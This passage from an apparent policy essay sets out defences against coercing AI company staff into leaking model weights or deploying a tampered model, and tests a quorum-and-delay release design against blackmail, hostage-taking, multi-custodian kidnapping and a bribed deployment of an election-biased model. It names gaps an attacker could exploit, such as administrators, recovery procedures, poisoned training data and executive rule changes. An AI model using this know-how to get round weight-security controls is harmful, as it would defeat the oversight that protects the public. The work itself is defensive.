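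The US military's experience with sexual assault is a closer comparison, because victims often fear both the offender and their own superiors. The military introduced confidential reporting in 2005. Total reports rose from 1,700 in 2004 to 2,374 in 2005 and 2,947 in 2006. Publicity and new training probably explain part of the increase. But 670 of the 2006 reports were still confidential at the end of the year, and some of those victims might otherwise have told nobody.

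Neither example shows how many coerced insiders would come forward. Martin and Mercer (2025) observe in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that many established personnel security practices have limited evidence that they work, so this gap is not unusual.

Even a modest increase in the chance that a threatened custodian reports would be valuable when several people must approve a release. Suppose a coercer needs three custodians, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is then 49 percent. If a trusted scheme raised each custodian's chance to 50 percent, the chance that at least one reports would rise to 88 percent.

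Staff also need reasons to believe the promise. The company could publish how many people had used the scheme and how many returned to their old jobs, as long as the numbers were large enough that individuals couldn't be identified. It should also keep in touch with custodians between checks. The UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021), written for companies whose staff need national security vetting, includes support and welfare procedures in the "aftercare" those companies must provide, along with monitoring and annual forms.

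### Protecting homes, families and names

RAND recommends physical protection and counterintelligence support at SL5 for senior officials and everyone who handles sensitive materials. The recommendation doesn't mention families, although RAND recognises elsewhere that coercers threaten friends and relatives. Starting this protection at SL5 also seems late, because a company at SL3 should already expect criminals like the Northern Bank gang.

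Guards are too expensive to provide for everyone with access. Keeping one guard outside a home around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $526,000 at $60 an hour. Protecting five custodians would cost $2.6 million a year, and protecting the 170 people to whom RAND would allow some form of access to the weights would cost about $89 million, assuming that none of them belonged to more than one group.

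Other measures are much cheaper. A security adviser can inspect the engineer's home, and the company can help remove the family's address from the databases of data brokers, which sell personal information. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a single request. Relatives should have the emergency number too, because a partner at home may notice a strange car before the engineer does.

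A guard at a custodian's home shows a coercer that the person inside is important, so the company should offer the same home security to everyone in the larger group that hides the five custodians. Job titles, online profiles and payroll bonuses can also identify the custodians.

Internal search tools could also reveal who the custodians are and when they will be abroad. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the engineer arrested in October had used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The company should therefore block such tools from accessing records of custodians' identities and travel.

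The quorum requirement should be public. In the late 1960s, after a series of robberies and killings of bus drivers, American cities began requiring passengers to drop exact fares into locked boxes that the drivers couldn't open. Robberies of drivers fell steeply, although some robbers in New York may have moved to the subway. An AI company that publishes its delay could also announce that no employee can release the weights alone.

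RAND wants companies at SL4 to keep details of their weight security secret, but this announcement needn't include names, places or equipment. It must be true, so no administrator should be able to override the quorum.

### What the companies were doing in 2026

*OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published in November. OpenAI had put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic had recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and told the newspaper that it used strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta housed its Superintelligence Lab in a building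 that other staff couldn't enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

These measures restrict and monitor employees, which would make it harder for a coerced employee to enter a room they aren't authorized to be in. The companies have disclosed much less about what they would do for an engineer whose family was in danger.

Former OpenAI employees thought the company had neglected more basic protections. Five people familiar with its practices told reporters that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Will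 DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Broad access increases the number of people worth threatening. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders and states, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and doesn't store model weights in the shared repository. According to AsiaOne, the company also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The size of that commitment suggests that the critics were at least partly right.

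### Privacy, nationality and weak vetting

Custodians would have to accept a lot of intrusion. Martin and Mercer say the purpose of personnel security is to build trust as well as reduce risk. Staff who feel watched may hide their problems, which would leave the company knowing less than before.

The law also limits how companies can vet, monitor and restrict their staff. A 1988 federal law stops most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, which the nuclear programme uses at random for some command-and-control posts. In California, an employer needs a person's written permission before hiring an agency to investigate their character or way of life, and employees can ask to see the data their employer holds on them. California also generally voids agreements not to join a competitor, which limits the restrictions a company can put on former custodians. Illinois requires written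 consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans. A company can comply with all these laws, but Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question.

Judging people by nationality would be unfair and probably self-defeating. A 2024 analysis by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Most of these researchers will never receive a threat, and a state that can't reach an employee's parents can offer money to someone else. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States after a federal campaign against Chinese espionage, and reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who expect suspicion are unlikely to report that someone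 has threatened their family.

Employers generally may not reject people for their national origin. The exception for jobs that require a government clearance doesn't cover jobs that only the company itself has classed as sensitive. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2024) require even government vetting to treat people with fairness, dignity and respect, and prohibit unlawful discrimination.

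The opposite objection is that private vetting is too weak, because a company can't search intelligence files or send investigators to question officials abroad. In a working version of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers two routes for the most sensitive staff. One is a partnership in which the government investigates and approves them, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws. The other is the private system of sensitivity levels, which companies could adopt alone, though information from the government would help them greatly. Government vetting seems necessary against the strongest states, at least for custodians, although no check can stop someone from threatening them.

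### When the law excuses someone who complied

American federal courts generally excuse a crime committed under duress only if the person had good reason to fear immediate death or serious injury, to themselves or someone else, and had no reasonable way to escape or get help. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant in a federal firearms case had to show that she had more likely than not acted under duress.

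An engineer who is blackmailed into copying the weights to hide an affair or keep a visa has no defence of duress, however desperate they feel. English law is similar. In 1985 an appeal court considered the case of a man who had smuggled cocaine while he was in debt and being threatened with death and with exposure as gay. The court held that only the threat of death or serious injury could excuse him, but that the debt and the threat of exposure didn't rule out the defence.

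Threats to relatives abroad are harder to judge. In 1984 the federal appeals court that covers California heard the case of a taxi driver from Bogotá who had swallowed balloons of cocaine and flown to Los Angeles. He said traffickers had threatened his wife and child, and that he hadn't gone to the Colombian police because he believed they were corrupt. The court ruled that a jury should hear his defence. An engineer in San Francisco whose parents live under a hostile government could make a similar argument, but a prosecutor would ask why the engineer hadn't called the FBI.

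A good reporting scheme makes that question harder to answer. If a custodian had a confidential phone line and a duress signal and used neither, a prosecutor could argue that they had a reasonable way to get help. The company can't promise anyone immunity from prosecution, and it should explain this before people agree to become custodians. But it can promise to pay for an independent lawyer, even for someone who gave in, and not to treat silence under threat as misconduct in itself.

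## One complete design tested against four threats

Suppose the imaginary company adopts most of the defences described so far. Its enclave runs only signed code and sends out at most 10 megabytes a second over the ordinary channel. A release of the weights needs any three of five custodians and takes effect at least 24 hours later. Any of 30 employees can stop the public model, and restarting it takes three custodians. A coercer will look for gaps between these rules. The easiest way to find them is to follow one normal release and then four attacks.

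### One release, from Monday to Wednesday

An engineer wants to copy the model to a data centre that the company already uses. Engineers who request releases can't be custodians, so nobody can both request and approve one.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The engineer names the model, the destination and a deadline, and explains why the copy is necessary |
| Monday afternoon | Another team checks that the file's fingerprint matches the version that passed safety review |
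| Tuesday 10:00 to 14:00 | Three custodians approve, each in a guarded room in a different city |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The 24-hour wait begins |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | A security desk in another city phones the engineer and the data centre, using numbers it already has |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Sealed hardware combines the three approvals into one signature, and the enclave lets out that one file |

The file leaves encrypted, and only approved chips at the destination can decrypt it. Adding a new destination counts as a change to the rules, which takes more people and a longer wait than a release.

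Each custodian's device shows the request in plain words, with a page or two of evidence. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before frontier training runs continue, and a shorter version of such a document would suit releases. It would state what protects the copy at its destination and who checked that protection. The custodians don't see who else has approved.

The company could run the rooms using the routine for the internet's main address key. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an administrator performs the steps in a script while a witness records any deviation. Three key holders must take part, but IANA tries to have at least four there in case one can't. The company would ask all five custodians to attend but need only three.

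Custodians leave their phones outside. Each has one real approval passphrase and can invent any number of panic ones, which produce the same screen as the real one. The wait begins after three apparent approvals, even if custodians used panic passphrases. But the sealed hardware treats a panic passphrase as a cancellation and alerts a small response team at another site.

Any custodian, the security desk or the engineer can also cancel alone. The system hides every cancellation until the 24 hours are over, so that its timing reveals nothing. The drawback is that an honest engineer may wait a day to learn about a typing error.

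The signature covers one file, one destination and one deadline. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an individual's internet-standard proposal with no official standing, similarly ties permission to a particular release so that nobody can reuse it for another. A tamper-evident log records the request, the evidence, the times and any cancellation. Only a separate quorum can decrypt the custodians' names.

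### The blackmailed researcher

At 22:00 on Sunday, a stranger messages a researcher and threatens to tell her husband about an affair unless she copies the weights by Friday evening. She logs in at 9:00 on Monday. She cannot open any file containing the weights and has no live session in which to look for one, so the first defence is already working before she decides whether to comply.

To obey, she would have to get two programs past the reviewers, one to compress the weights and one to hide them in ordinary traffic. Even if both were already running at 9:00 on Monday and used 1 percent of the channel, only about 37 gigabytes would leave by 17:00 on Friday, less than a third of a copy of the weights compressed 16-fold.

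The blackmailer may not believe the employee when she says she can't get him the weights. A public statement that no employee can release them alone would support her. He may then ask for something smaller instead of revealing the affair, because once he reveals it he has nothing left to threaten her with.

This second demand is more dangerous. She could describe a training method from memory or add a few hundred poisoned documents to the training data. A reviewer might find the documents, but no output limit will stop her from describing the method.

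She is best off reporting the threat on Monday morning. The company pauses her access without stating a reason, as it does for many people every month, and pays for her lawyer. The blackmailer sees only that her login no longer works. Her husband may still learn about the affair, and the company can't prevent that.

### A family held overnight

At 19:00 on Monday, two men enter a custodian's home and take her husband and son hostage. They tell her to approve a release to a data centre where they have an accomplice. An engineer they had bribed requested the release that morning.

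She reaches the guarded room at 10:00 on Tuesday and is alone for the first time in 15 hours. She can use a panic passphrase there without being seen. If she is too frightened to use it, the quorum still protects the weights, because two other custodians would also have to approve the request, which the security desk is about to question.

The men can see only whether the file arrives, not how many custodians approved or which passphrase she used. By the earlier estimate, a coercer who controls one custodian has a 52 percent chance of correctly guessing whether she obeyed, so they learn almost nothing from a failed release.

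If two colleagues approved the request by mistake before 14:00, the file would leave at 14:00 on Wednesday, and the men would have to hold the family for 43 hours. At the earlier guess of a 3 percent chance each hour that someone outside notices, the chance of the men being discovered in that time would be 73 percent.

If she does send a signal, the response team has to find out what is happening without phoning her. A booklet on kidnap calls, summarised by NCJRS, a US justice library, suggests procedures for locating the supposed hostage and keeping an emergency profile of each employee and their family. A profile might name the son's school, where police could discreetly ask whether he had arrived. The company should protect these profiles as carefully as its vetting files, because they would be useful to a kidnapper.

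The booklet also suggests making the caller prove the claim, and warns that a caller who allows very little time is more likely to be bluffing. Humanitarian Outcomes, which publishes security guidance for aid organisations, notes that virtual kidnappings, in which the caller only pretends to hold someone, have become more common. Training custodians to ask for proof could end some of these cases within minutes, but they should not try this when armed men are already in the house.

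No weights leave in this case, but the family is still in danger. Police have until Wednesday afternoon to reach them, if the men wait for the file. The men might demand money instead, or hurt someone when the release fails. *Tiger Kidnappings*, from the insurer AXA XL, describes severe distress among people forced into such crimes. The custodian will therefore probably need long paid leave, and may never want the job again.

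### Three custodians at once

A coercer who knows the design needs three custodians, an engineer to make the request, and someone at the destination who can extract the weights from the chips. Current hardware doesn't fully prevent that extraction. The attack would take a state or a very capable gang. Professional Security's *Tiger kidnap warning* reports that most tiger kidnaps involve an insider in some way, so a former employee may have supplied the plan and the custodians' names.

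At 20:00 on Monday, teams enter three custodians' homes in three cities. By 14:00 on Tuesday, all three custodians have apparently approved the request. The file would leave at 14:00 on Wednesday, 42 hours after the attack began. If the hourly chance that someone notices something wrong at each household is 3 percent, as guessed, the chance that someone notices at least one before the file leaves is 98 percent. If the teams are careful enough to reduce the hourly chance to 0.3 percent, the overall chance falls to 32 percent.

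The approvals are valid unless a victim signals, so a duress signal is the first defence that can work. If each of the three victims independently has a 50 percent chance of sending one successfully, the chance that all three fail is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 percent, which leaves an 87.5 percent chance that at least one signal gets through.

But the three custodians are not independent, because the coercer can tell each of them that all three families will suffer if the release fails. Suppose half of all coercers are much more frightening than the rest. The table keeps each victim's average chance of signalling at one half, but varies how much that chance depends on the coercer. The last column assumes the company required four approvals, so the coercer had to threaten four custodians.

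| Chance of signalling, less frightening coercer | Chance of signalling, more frightening coercer | At least one warning from three victims | At least one warning from four victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 70% | 30% | 81.5% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 63.5% | 67% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, three victims are no better than one, because they all signal or all stay silent. For a given average chance of signalling, any variation in fear lowers the chance of a warning. The average of one half is probably optimistic, since AXA XL writes that victims of tiger kidnaps rarely risk alerting the police. If each victim signalled only 10 percent of the time, even three independent victims would produce a warning in just 27 percent of attacks.

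The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because a single cause can defeat several guards at once, as shared fear does here, and partly because of shirking, where each guard relies on the others. A custodian who believes that a colleague has already sent the signal has less reason to take the risk. If this reduced each victim's chance of sending a warning from 50 percent to below 21 percent, three victims would be less likely to produce a warning than one acting alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

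This is a reason to add checks that don't depend on frightened people. If the security desk had a 60 percent chance of detecting a false request, however frightened the victims were, the company would stop 85 percent of the attacks in the third row of the table instead of 63.5 percent. A fourth required custodian would raise the figure only to 67 percent. So the company should spend its money on the desk and train its staff to ask awkward questions.

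At 14:00 on Wednesday the coercer sees either the file or a cancellation with no reason given. A cancellation doesn't reveal which victim sent a signal, or whether the desk simply did its job. The response team has had up to 28 hours since the first approval to find the families, but it must carry out three rescues at about the same time. On these figures, the weights still leave in about 15 percent of attacks.

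### An altered model kept running

The last victim is the manager who releases new versions of the model to the public. A foreign government has bribed a researcher to make a version that favours one side in an election. On Friday afternoon, the government tells the manager that his brother will go to prison unless he deploys this version and keeps it running over the weekend.

At 16:00 he tries to deploy the altered version, but the servers reject it because its fingerprint doesn't match any version that passed review. He then declares an emergency and persuades a tired colleague that the new version fixes a serious flaw. Emergency repairs need only two engineers, so the altered model goes to 1 percent of users at 16:20 and to everyone at 16:35.

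At 17:10 an employee on another team notices that the model's answers to a daily set of political questions have changed, and uses the stop switch. The service returns to the last approved version. The government orders the manager to restart the altered model, but he can't do so without three custodians. After a stop, the emergency route also stays closed until the custodians have reviewed what happened.

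A panic password would be useless to the manager in this case, because the government can question the public model and see whether he obeyed. His best protection is that any of 30 people could have stopped the model and he obviously couldn't have prevented them. He would lose this protection if he could clear alerts, so nobody who releases models should be able to.

If the service handled a million conversations an hour, about 586,000 would have taken place with the altered model. Limiting emergency repairs to 1 percent of conversations for an hour instead of 15 minutes would have reduced that to about 8,300, if someone had noticed just as quickly. But in a genuine emergency, the longer limit would leave almost all users with the flaw for another 45 minutes.

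A subtler change might go unnoticed until the repair expired after 24 hours, and by then it would have affected about 24 million conversations. If the bribed researcher had planted the bias before the safety review and the reviewers had missed it, the altered model would have had an approved fingerprint. The manager could then have released it in good faith, and the government wouldn't have needed to threaten him.

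### Administrators, recovery and executives

A coercer who studied these four cases might bypass the custodians and look for someone who can change the system around them.

The administrators of the approval system are an obvious target. The thieves who deceived Bybit's signers used a developer's access to the wallet software. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during that developer's normal hours, and their code affected only certain Bybit wallets. Another customer testing the same page would have found nothing wrong. The company should therefore test the custodians' own devices by sending practice requests with deliberate errors and asking the custodians what their screens showed.

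Administrators should also work in pairs. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that a larger force allows two or more people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-man rule. Keeping two administrators on duty at all hours would take at least nine people working 40 hours a week. If the company allows changes to the approval system only during office hours, three or four people are enough.

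Recovery procedures are harder to secure, because they are meant for situations where the normal rules can't work. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), using the internet's address key requires three of seven people from outside organisations. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups requires five of seven, and each holder must prove every year that they still have their share. But if the outside key holders can't attend and a signature is about to expire, staff can proceed without them. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff film the event, sign statements about it and drill open the safe deposit box. The policy publishes the PIN for every smartcard, "11223344", so anyone with enough cards needs no secret from their holders.

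This is reasonable for IANA, because large parts of the internet could stop working if the signatures expired. A company with a second copy of its weights has no such deadline and shouldn't have a drill. Otherwise, a coercer could order three custodians to stay home and then threaten the smaller group that runs the recovery. At the imaginary company, recovery should need four of the five custodians and take a week. If two of them lose their shares, the company should give up that copy.

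Senior executives may be able to bypass all the controls by changing the rules. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision. A coercer who reached the right executive might need nobody else. IANA requires a committee to approve any change to its key policy or deviation from it, and records each one.

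The imaginary company could require four custodians and a board committee to approve any change to the release rules, then wait a week before the change takes effect. The chief executive could still dismiss custodians and appoint obedient ones. If new custodians' approvals don't count for the first month, the board has time to ask why, say, three custodians left at once. These safeguards don't stop a government with legal power over the company, because it can openly give orders to the whole board.

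### Rehearsing without hurting anyone

A company can talk through all four cases in an afternoon with the custodians, the security desk and someone from the police. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Kidnap response*, written for aid agencies, says that written plans are valuable but that the people assigned to respond matter more. It asks senior managers to judge honestly how well they and their staff cope in a crisis, since most people don't like to admit that they find it hard. A rehearsal gives managers a way to find out before a real kidnapping.

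The Missouri State Highway Patrol advises businesses to agree a code word with the police in advance, so that if the police phone after a silent alarm, an employee can confirm a robbery without the robbers realising. The security desk could agree a similar word with each custodian for its routine calls about releases.

Custodians should also practise with the real equipment. Every three months, each could use a panic passphrase on a request to release a worthless file, while the company timed the response. Five custodians would produce 20 trials a year. Even if all 20 worked, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, so the company would need several years of drills to be confident that the rate was low. The drills would test whether custodians remembered the passphrase and whether the equipment worked, but not whether someone would send the signal with their family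 in danger.

The drills should not be made more frightening. In April 2013 two masked men burst into a staff meeting at a school in Halfway, Oregon, and fired blanks at the teachers, who hadn't been told it was a drill. One teacher later sued, saying the drill had left her with post-traumatic stress. Custodians and their families should know the date of any rehearsal, and nobody should act it out in their homes. Every participant needs a word that ends the exercise at once. A supervisor should hold a list of the practice requests, so the response team can treat any signal not on it as real.

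But the response team shouldn't know in advance what the test will involve. American nuclear power plants must defend themselves against a mock attack at least once every three years. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test, which made their good results unreliable.

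Whoever plays the coercer should know the design thoroughly. Bunn and Sagan point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A recently retired custodian would be a good choice because they know which steps their colleagues tend to skip.
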